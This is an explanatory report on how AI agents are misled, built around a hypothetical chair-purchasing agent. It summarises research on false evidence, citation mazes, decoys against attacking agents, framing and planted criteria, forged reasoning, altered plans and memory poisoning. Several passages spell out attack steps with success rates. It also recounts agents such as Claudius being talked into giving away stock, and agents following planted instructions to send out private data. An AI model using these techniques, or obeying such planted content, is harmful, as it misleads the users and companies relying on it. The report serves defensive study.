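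Zhan and colleagues call this the punishment of honesty. If the effect is real, an honest laboratory that reports its uncertainty is at a disadvantage against a supplier that doesn't, and a competitor could discredit a true claim by restating it in cautious language. However, the evidence is thin. The percentages for each model imply only about 15 true claims in each version, and a total of roughly ten errors with cautious wording and five without. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 account for the whole increase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 did slightly better with cautious claims.

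The same researchers tested two simple defences. One was a filter that discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other was a prompt instructing the agent to examine tool results critically. The false passages succeeded 41% of the time without a defence, 22% with the filter and 14% with the prompt. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and 54% with the prompt. Well-written false evidence resembles ordinary text, so a defence that relies on wording also discards a lot of good evidence. The alternative is to check claims against independent sources and trace where those claims came from.

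### Citation mazes

An adversary can also waste an agent's time without convincing it of anything. Zhan and colleagues asked agents to write literature reviews using records of 9,878 real scientific papers, to which they added fake papers that cited one another in loops of two, three or five steps. Agents could make only ten tool calls per task, so following the fake references left them fewer calls for real papers.

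They counted a run as trapped if the agent opened at least one fake paper, and measured the waste as

steps on fake papers / steps on all papers

The newer models went into these mazes more often than they believed false passages.

| Model | Drift rate, half the passages false | Entered a maze | Steps on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
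| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Mean | 42.5% | 72.7% | 35.9% |

Citation mazes are a borderline case of false evidence, because the references are false but the agent is trapped by its own habit of following them. Among the older models, DeepSeek-V3 noted that it could not retrieve the basic papers on its topic and rated its confidence as medium. It still kept following fake references, and it returned to the start of a maze more often than any other model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also noticed that papers were missing, but it stopped and relied on what it had learned in training. For the purchasing agent, a maze could be a group of dealers' websites that each send the agent to another for the certificate.

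The two kinds of damage often occur together. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 cited the fake papers in their reviews as important sources, so they had been deceived as well as delayed. Endless loops were rare. Across the older models, agents returned to a fake paper two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. They avoided the maze in 41.5% of runs, and in most of the others they went through part of it and then stopped or ran out of calls.

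Zhan and colleagues tested whether both attacks exploit the same weakness by training a simple statistical model to predict one attack's success from the details of a run, then applying it to the other attack. The model ranked a successful attack above a failed one 55% of the time in one direction and 58% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Wording, such as the amount of hedging, predicted whether an agent would believe a false passage, while the number of tool calls predicted whether it would enter a maze. An agent that weighs claims carefully may still open every reference it finds.

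The researchers' figures for whole models don't support their further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. In both groups, the two models with the lowest drift rates also entered the fewest mazes. One of these, Llama 3, entered few only because it seldom used its tools. It opened a paper and looked up its references in just 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 led into a maze. Five models per group are too few for a firm conclusion about the ranking. It is safer to conclude that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Qwen3.5 was average at resisting false passages and entered almost every maze.

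### Planted pages on public systems

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried to plant a falsehood in publicly available AI systems. He had received a tip that people were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing articles on their own websites, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. So he wrote a page on his personal site, which gets little traffic, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page described a contest in South Dakota and ranked him first.

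Germain wrote the page in 20 minutes, according to his *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, and both systems then named him as the champion when people asked. He had no special access to either system and did not use the search-matching tricks of the laboratory attacks. His page still met both conditions in Zou and colleagues' analysis, because the systems found it and then repeated its claim.

Germain's choice of subject made this easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could easily dominate the results. Planting a false answer to a question that thousands of pages discuss would be harder. Germain's test shows the attack can work on major public systems, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often it succeeds.

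Many commercial questions are nearly as obscure as Germain's. A search for good office chairs returns many competing pages, but a search for the fire rating of one little-known model may return only what its manufacturer has published. The purchasing agent has to look up details like that before it can place an order.

### Decoys against attacking agents

Security teams now also use false evidence against AI agents that break into computer networks. They have long used canaries, which are fake passwords or files that raise an alarm when someone uses or opens them, and honeypots, which are whole fake systems. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) adapted the idea to language models. Its defences disguised valuable systems, planted bait to expose AI intruders, and trapped agents in loops like the citation mazes.

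AI agents seem to fall for decoys more readily than people do. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports a test by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive attributes this to training on public security data, which leads models to open anything that resembles the fake login details they have read about. He adds that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy.

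Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, has tried to make decoys stop an attack as well as reveal it. Its first method, in July 2026, used a short text inside a canary to trigger the attacking model's safety rules, so that the model refused to continue. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the share of runs in which agents completed at least one line of attack fell from 91% to 15%. This method exploits a model's refusals rather than its beliefs, and Tracebit had not tested it on models with their safety training removed.

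In October 2026 Tracebit added methods that rely on false evidence. Its paper *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes nine of them, tested on seven models in a copy of a company's cloud systems. In one, a fake security report labelled real targets as canaries. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving alone systems they could have broken into. The report worked without giving any instructions, because the agents knew about canaries and tried to avoid them. Another method supplied endless worthless data, and the model GLM worked through 825 pages made of the same six fragments.

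With all nine methods in place, OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the methods cut successful attacks by up to 91% and raised the cost of a success by up to 23-fold. But when the fake report was the only method in use, Astra reached its objectives sooner than without it. Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, though it compared each method with a control and made ten runs per model. Some agents noticed that the cloud environment was fake, which may have changed how they behaved.

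Other tests show smaller benefits. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that placed decoys next to a real weakness and reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. It also cites evidence that prompting can make agents good at spotting honeypots. But knowing about decoys may still slow an attacker down. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those who merely heard that there might be decoys made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake.

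Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. He built a small records service with a page that leaked a real password, and had a model with 4 billion parameters attack it in 20 sessions for each of three set-ups. The agent stole the records in every session with the leak open and in none with the leak closed. Replacing the leaked password with a fake one also stopped every theft, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair alone. But it did allow the system to identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of the 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, where the leak was open and the decoys were only placed nearby, a somewhat larger model ignored them and took the real password within six requests.

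Canaries depend on honest users never touching them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent with legitimate work to do had the correct password in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake with a canary that its own company left in the document store. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used.

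## Steering an agent's judgement with framing, planted criteria and persuasion

A supplier can win the purchasing agent's order by framing a true fact favourably, without forging a certificate or injecting a command. Suppose buyers return one in ten chairs from both the supplier and a competitor. If the supplier writes that nine in ten buyers keep the chair, while the competitor writes that one in ten returns it, the agent may prefer the supplier's chair even though it has read the same fact about both.

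Steering an agent's judgement with framing or planted criteria is manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion relies on evidence that withstands the person's scrutiny. Deception is one form of manipulation. In other forms, every stated fact may be true, and the manipulator changes only how much weight the target gives each one.

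A supplier could manipulate the purchasing agent in several ways:

- Framing: it presents a fact in the wording that favours it, as with the buyers who keep their chairs.
- Anchoring: it gives an early figure that pulls later judgements towards it. After a list price of €240, an offer of €149 looks like a bargain.
- Selective truth: it lists the four durability tests that the chair passed and leaves out the one it failed, which can also amount to deception.
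- Planted criteria: it supplies a rule for judging the offers, such as ranking them by length of warranty.
- Forged reasoning or plans: it writes text that resembles the agent's own working, for example a finished comparison of all the quotes or an extra step in the agent's plan.
- Sustained persuasion: its sales representative answers each of the agent's objections, message after message, until the agent agrees to a deposit.

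### Framing and anchoring

Framing can affect a model's answers even in simple arithmetic. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare two people, for instance by how much each spent. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". They put each problem to six models in 14 versions, some of which mentioned one of the three words in a leading question or remark. For each answer *y*, they calculated

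DirErr(*y*) = (times the model wrongly answered *y*) / (problems where *y* was wrong)

With neutral wording, the models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer. When the prompt suggested equality, the error rate for "equal" rose as high as 94%. Smaller models were generally easier to steer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A purchasing agent that works out the totals before comparing two quotes should therefore be safer than one that answers at once.

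Some framing effects may come from models imitating psychology textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on a choice between a sure option and a gamble, described in terms of gains or losses. When no label identified the type of experiment, the model almost always took the sure option, and the wording made hardly any difference. A framing effect appeared only with the label, so results from famous experiments may not predict how an agent reads a quote.

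Other parts of the context can also affect an agent's judgement. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that models agreed less with the same statements when told that the author was Chinese. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which shopping agents that read traumatic stories before choosing groceries picked less nutritious baskets.

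*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which some seller agents were instructed to use an anchor. The results resembled those from studies of people, but a reasoning model was less susceptible to anchoring. However, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model to ignore the anchor was enough to counter the bias. They recommend collecting information from many angles. The purchasing agent could do this by gathering several independent prices before it opens the supplier's offer.

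### The price of a sentence

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested ordinary sales phrases on shopping agents. They had 17 models choose between two products in an online shop and added one line under the title of one product, such as a claim that it was a best seller. When the products had the same rating and price, the added line raised the chance of choosing that product by 53 percentage points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o.

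The researchers conclude that agents are more susceptible than people, but the evidence for these added lines is mixed. When thirty people made the same choices with the products' original ratings and prices, the lines shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Under those conditions, eight of the models shifted more than people did, by up to 37 points, and nine shifted less. The researchers had no human comparison for the matched products, where the lines shifted the models' choices most. Some lines also contained useful information, such as an offer of a second item for free, so following them was not always a mistake.

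Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, expressed such effects in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium *g* for which

*S*(*g*) ≤ ½

where *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence. They varied the order of the products so that a habit of picking the first one would not distort the result. The table shows price-equivalents for headphones.

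| Model | "#1 best-selling", over 100,000 buyers | Experts recommend it | Only a few left | 9 in 10 keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting choices at equal prices would have been misleading. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as having only a few left in 95% of trials, but a 1.6% price rise cancelled that advantage. It chose the product with the sentence about buyers who keep it in only 72% of trials, but cancelling that advantage took a 22.3% price rise. If this carried over to two identical chairs at €120, the supplier could charge about €27 more per chair and still be chosen half the time. When it was chosen, the company would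 pay about €8,000 extra for 300 chairs, at a price still below the manager's limit of €150 per chair.

A low price-equivalent can mean that a sentence has little influence or that the model gives price a lot of weight, so the table doesn't rank the models by gullibility. The researchers used only six product pairs each for headphones and coffee machines, and rewording the request moved some figures by up to about 8 points. The models are no longer the newest, but listing order still swayed current ones in Manic's shopping test.

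### Planted criteria and forged reasoning

An adversary can also plant criteria that change the standard the agent applies to the same task. The manager asked for 300 chairs at no more than €150 and didn't mention warranties. A supplier could write in its quote that professional buyers reject any chair with a warranty under ten years, then eliminate the competing offers one by one. An agent that adopts this rule still believes it is choosing the best supplier for the manager.

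Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, tested this method on models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Their attack has four steps:

1. A language model lists reasons why known examples belong to their class. One reason for calling an email spam might be that it contains a link.
2. Software groups similar reasons and keeps one from each group.
3. The model looks for reasons that don't apply to the attacker's own text, for instance because the spam email has no link.
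4. It writes an addition to the email that presents these reasons as the rules for spam, checks the email against them and concludes that it is legitimate.

The attack works because such rules are usually only rough guides, and most spam doesn't match all of them. Liu and colleagues counted how often the attack changed a classification that the model had originally got right.

| Attack and target | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
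|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack on Gemma 3 27B | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Criteria without the forged reasoning, same model | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |
| Full attack on a model with StruQ | 47.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Full attack on a model with SecAlign | 15.2% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train a model to follow its real instructions rather than commands in outside text. Liu and colleagues describe planted criteria as a blind spot for such defences. This fits the results for StruQ, but SecAlign stopped most attacks on two of the three tasks.

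The forged reasoning contributed a lot to the attack's success. It ends with the wrong answer, so some models may have copied that answer instead of applying the planted rule. The criteria alone still changed about half of Gemma's correct answers.

A monitor that checks whether the agent is still doing its job would probably miss this attack. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma extra instructions, such as using a particular output format. It followed the format instruction 98% of the time under the criteria attack, compared with at most 49% under attacks that injected commands. The model's measured attention to its original instructions dropped during the criteria attack, which could help detection, but the researchers did not test this measure against an attack revised to keep that attention high. All five target models were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and they made single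 judgements rather than working through a long task.

An attacker can also spread forged reasoning over several documents. *FORGE* (2026) describes an attack on research agents in which each planted document argues step by step from an uncontroversial starting point to a claim. Together, the claims form a longer argument for the attacker's conclusion. Documents that argued for their claims were more persuasive than documents that only stated them. For the purchasing agent, one page might explain why cheap gas springs wear out, another why wear leads to injuries, and a third why only one manufacturer avoids the problem.

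### Altered plans

Some agents write a plan before they start and consult it after each step. An adversary who can change this plan doesn't have to persuade the agent, because the agent treats the altered plan as its own.

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) inserted steps into the plans of Agent-E, a web agent running on GPT-4o. They wrote 15 cases for each of four goals and ran each case five times. Some inserted steps were unrelated to the user's task, while others fitted its subject.

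| Attacker's goal | Success of steps that fitted the task |
|---|---|
| Make the agent express a chosen opinion | 94.7% |
| Make it advertise a product | 78.7% |
| Make it send out private data | 35.6% |
| Make it give a false answer to a factual question | 18.7% |

Steps unrelated to the task succeeded less often, at 70.7% for opinions and 0% for both facts and private data. The researchers raised the success rate for private data to 53.3% by linking the user's task to the theft through a plausible intermediate step. For example, the purchasing agent's plan could go from comparing delivery costs to looking up the company's address and contacts, and then to sending them to a supposed freight service.

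It matters whether the manager's request calls for a fact or an opinion. An agent can check which chairs cost less than €150, but no single fact contradicts a planted opinion about which chair is best.

In a separate set of 45 web tasks, warnings and delimiters greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection, but attackers who altered Agent-E's plans still extracted private data in 46% of cases. Patlan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could edit the agent's stored context, for example through a compromised browser extension. Most suppliers can't do that, so these figures describe the damage after a break-in, not the risk of an agent reading a supplier's brochure.

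### Persuasion over many turns

A sales representative who gets replies can learn which arguments work, as attackers could in Cisco's longer conversations. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and scarcity, raised models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests they should refuse.

Language models are also effective persuaders, so a supplier could automate the persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models tried to reverse attitudes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 succeeded least often, at 82.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 98.8%. These figures measure the models' skill at persuading others, not their resistance to persuasion.

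### The shop at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal got an AI shopkeeper to give away nearly all its stock. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had set up the shop in the newsroom to see how an agent would cope with money and human colleagues. The agent, called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It ordered goods, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Joanna Stern, who stocked the shelves, described the three-week experiment in an article that also appeared in To Vima.

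The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. Within days it was more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic then introduced a second version, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Seymour ended the giveaways, and for a while Claudius again refused discounts and special requests. The reporter Katherine Long then forged company documents.

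| What the journalists did | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long argued over more than 140 messages that Claudius was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 | Sustained persuasion in support of a false story about the agent's identity | It announced a free-for-all, meant to last one day |
| Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging | False claim about a rule, without any document | It cut all prices to zero |
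| Staff talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" | Persuasion | It bought the console and gave it away |
| Long showed it a PDF stating that the business existed partly to bring fun to the staff | False evidence | Claudius took up the case with Seymour |
| She added minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales | False evidence, used to claim authority | Seymour accepted the decision after discussing it with Claudius, and everything was free again |

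The PlayStation is the clearest case of persuasion, since a promotion could attract customers, although this one made no commercial sense. With the forged minutes, the agents' mistake was to accept the document as genuine, because obeying would have been correct if a real board had suspended sales. In the Soviet story, persuasion and falsehood are hard to separate because the long argument made an absurd claim seem acceptable.

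Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. The model also had fewer safeguards than the Claude models offered to customers. The journalists were trying to make it fail, and nobody ran a comparison without the forged documents, so we can't tell from this case how often a normal shop agent would fail or which document mattered most.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) offers another explanation, based on shops in the company's own offices. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Seymour cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

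### Where argument and advertising end

Advertising is meant to influence buyers, and a supplier may present its chairs favourably. Buecheler and colleagues treat truthfulness as the limit in their own research and use only sentences they stipulate to be true. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) similarly counts compelling framings as persuasion if they involve no lies or threats. By this standard, the sentence about buyers who keep their chairs is acceptable, even though it can outweigh a large price difference without adding any information.

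The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that people commonly call manipulative even though they involve no false statements, such as nagging or heightening someone's fear of an alternative. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common. Some say manipulation bypasses reason, while others describe it as trickery or pressure.

Software that looks for manipulative text has to distinguish it from honest information. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), a language model scores product descriptions for features such as stacked credentials, inflated customer numbers and artificial urgency, and is instructed not to penalise ordinary factual statements. But the model is given only the text, so it cannot check whether "only four left" reflects the actual stock or is false urgency.

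One way to test whether the supplier's wording swayed the agent is to restate the supplier's facts neutrally and run the agent again. If the agent now chooses a different chair, the wording determined its choice. If it chooses the same chair, the manager should still check whether its reason serves the manager's goals. Evidence that cheaper chairs need replacing after three years is a good reason, even if the supplier presents it out of self-interest. A warranty rule that eliminates every competitor may serve only the supplier. The test can't detect whether the supplier left out unfavourable facts, because the neutral version omits them too.

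### Accepting good corrections

An agent that never changed its mind would resist all these methods, but it would also ignore corrections that keep it from breaking the law. At Anthropic, the agents Claudius and Seymour were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Another employee got Claudius to drop an offer to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

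Stating the user's preferences clearly helps an agent resist steering. When Cherep and colleagues told their shopping agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect on the agents' choices, while price and ratings still mattered. But the agents tended to treat a stated preference as an absolute rule. If the manager mentions only price, the purchasing agent may ignore a sound warning about safety. The manager should therefore state every criterion that matters and say which ones a supplier's arguments are allowed to change.

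Anthropic got better results from fixed procedures than from a supervising agent. Claudius had to look up both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. A similar rule could require the purchasing agent to record the original criteria, name the new fact that justifies any change of mind, and compare all the suppliers again on the same terms. This would let the agent respond to new facts such as the onion law without being swayed by a repeated sales pitch.

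To see whether such a rule works, testers need to give the agent good corrections as well as bad ones. The experiments on framing, criteria and plans measured only how far agents gave in. If *G* is the share of good corrections that an agent accepts and *B* the share of bad ones, then

*G* − *B*

shows how well it tells them apart. An agent that accepts everything scores 0, and so does one that accepts nothing. An agent that accepts 90% of good corrections and 30% of bad ones scores 0.6. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake, since one bad correction could lose the company €45,000 while a rejected good one might only delay the order by a day.

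## False memories: planting, recall and protection

In March, a supplier emails the purchasing agent and mentions in passing that the manager wants the supplier's invoices paid without a second check. The agent, which is comparing quotes for chairs, saves the remark as one of the manager's preferences, then buys the chairs elsewhere. In June, the manager asks for desks from the same supplier, and the agent retrieves the note and pays an inflated invoice without a second check. The supplier has poisoned the agent's memory by getting it to store a false entry that it retrieved and used in a later session.

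### One exposure, many sessions

An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the agent's context every time it works. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues point out. The average number of bad actions that result from one planted text is roughly

*w* × *n* × *u*

Here *w* is the chance that the agent stores the false entry, *n* is the number of later sessions in which the entry could matter, and *u* is the chance that the agent retrieves and follows it in each session. If *w* is 5%, *n* is 40 sessions with one payment each, and *u* is 50%, each email causes one bad payment on average. An injection that works 5% of the time and leaves nothing in memory would cause one bad payment for every twenty emails.

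The supplier doesn't need to know when the company will next buy furniture, and the delay also makes the attack harder to catch. A filter that screens incoming text in June finds nothing, because the false sentence is already in the company's own memory store. An investigator who reads the log of the June session sees only a stored preference, and may have to search three months of records to find the email.

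A false-memory attack fails if the agent doesn't save the false entry, doesn't retrieve it later, or retrieves it but doesn't act on it. Researchers therefore measure these three stages separately.

### Early attacks and selective memory

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the research back to two earlier attacks. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. Each false entry included a trigger phrase, tuned so that any later question containing it would retrieve that entry. MINJA (2025) needed no such access, because the attacker talked to the agent like an ordinary user and led it to save false chains of reasoning. However, the attacker had to write a separate text for each question. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues that both attacks are impractical against a personal agent, because an outsider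 would need the user's login to talk to it. MINJA is more realistic where colleagues share one assistant.

Both attacks also assumed a memory that keeps whatever it receives. Many current systems are selective. A language model extracts what seems important from a conversation, rewrites it as short facts and discards the rest. To test the effect of this selection, Wang and colleagues gave agents 2,000 ordinary memories, planted one false entry and asked 100 questions containing the trigger. The table shows how often a personal assistant followed the false entry when using each of four memory systems, one that stores text unchanged and three that are selective.

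| Attack | Text stored unchanged | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to conversation | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Selective memory protected the assistant against the older attacks by accident. The model that extracted memories dropped the trigger as noise, stored it separately from the falsehood, or reworded it so that later questions no longer matched. MemPoison gets around this by making the trigger look like a name, which models tend to copy exactly, and by writing a sentence in which the name and the falsehood depend on each other. A memory system that selects for importance and coherence will keep a falsehood that appears to have both. In a test without the connecting sentence, the attack never succeeded.

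Which model decides what to store also matters. When a separate program wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, an open-source agent where Opus 4.6 also chose what to save, the model stored the false entry in 20% of attempts and followed it in 12%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps a model more when it decides what to store than when it uses stored memories. But the two tests used different agents, so other differences may have contributed.

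### How a false entry gets written

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent writes to memory. In one, a text tells the agent to save something and supplies the wording. In the other three, the model chooses the words, so an attacker can plant a false memory without a command by supplying text that seems worth keeping.

The researchers tested six classes of attack on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 test cases. The first figure in each table cell is the share of attempts in which the agent stored the false entry. The second is the share of those stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a later session.

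| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A direct instruction to remember something | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction | The same claim in many places, so that a summary keeps it | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
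| Policy-conformant fact | A plausible false fact, with no instruction | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a similar task that went well | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Skill procedure | A task that leads the agent to save a harmful step in a procedure | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

Multiplying the two figures gives the success rate of the whole attack. It is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes for conditional commands, and 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes for plausible false facts.

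Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memories into its standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves them only when the model calls a search tool. An agent that remembers more readily is more useful on long projects, but Dash and colleagues found that it is also easier to poison.

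Hermes can also revise its saved procedures after using them. A harmful step that causes no error counts as confirmed, and later revisions may depend on it. This follows from the design of Hermes, but the researchers did not measure it over many runs. They also simplified some of the attacks by placing labelled emails and web pages directly in the context rather than having the agent fetch them.

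### A study of sleeper memories

The most detailed measurements come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which studies "sleeper memories", false entries about the user that have no effect until a later conversation touches on their subject. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to process, and cannot see the memory store or take part in the later conversation.

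The researchers paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents, with things an attacker might want the assistant to remember. Of the 700 pairs, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for example by inventing a preferred brand or a criminal conviction. The other 200 were meant to change what it does, for example by making it upload finished files to an outside address.

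One reusable text had to work for all of these goals. One language model generated versions of the text and another analysed why each had failed, until the search produced a version that also worked on models not used in the search. An attempt counted as a success only if the stored entry had the meaning the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested six models with two memory designs. In one, the model calls a tool to save a memory. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. The table shows how often the false entry got into memory.

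| Model | Own tool, conversation goals | Own tool, action goals | Separate manager, conversation goals | Separate manager, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

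The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. A simpler method, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, never worked on Claude with its own memory tool and worked less than 5% of the time on the GPT models. Testing only that method would have made these models seem nearly immune.

A separate memory manager usually made the attack harder, because the assistant first had to repeat the false content in its reply and the manager then had to select it for saving. *MemPoison*, by contrast, found that Claude was safer when it chose its own memories, but there the falsehood came through the chat itself, where a separate manager could save it without Claude's help. A separate manager therefore protects the user only if it doesn't read the attacker's text directly.

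The rates also depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything when the harness presented documents and memory in OpenAI's style, but resisted more often when the harness followed Claude's or Gemini's style. Claude's resistance to action goals mostly survived such changes, which suggests that it comes partly from training. When Claude didn't save a false memory about the user's views or preferences, it openly refused in 41.9% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Gemini. Claude also often told the user that the document contained an injection, and without such a warning the user has no reason to distrust the document's other claims.

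### Retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues placed false entries in memory themselves, because Claude would otherwise have had only about a dozen action entries, too few to measure the later stages fairly. They asked each model to save the entry in its own words, and used another model's version if it refused. They then ran 200 conversations and 200 agent tasks in new sessions without the original document. Half of the requests were related to the false entry.

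A memory manager that chose entries by relevance retrieved the false entry for 90 to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it retrieved the entry in 3 to 8% of conversations and 13 to 18% of agent tasks. The next table shows how often the model followed the entry once it was in the context.

| Model | Related conversation | Unrelated conversation | Related agent task | Unrelated agent task |
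|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

The paper's headline range of 60 to 89% comes from the column for related agent tasks. It covers only what happens after the agent retrieves the false entry, so it is not the success rate of the whole attack.

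The gap between related and unrelated requests comes from how relevant the note seems. When the manager asks for desks, a note about how to pay furniture suppliers looks like background that a good assistant should use, and the agent can follow it while still appearing to do exactly what the manager asked. The same note is out of place and easy to ignore when the manager asks for a train timetable.

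Ignoring a false entry doesn't remove it, however. Except for Claude, the models seldom refused such an entry openly and mostly ignored it, so it could still take effect when a later request came closer to its subject.

Instructions to send private data to outsiders were among the hardest to plant in memory, but once they were there, agents followed them in 44 to 67% of tasks, more often than most other planted instructions. A model that hesitates to save such an instruction from a document may treat it as the user's normal procedure once it is in memory.

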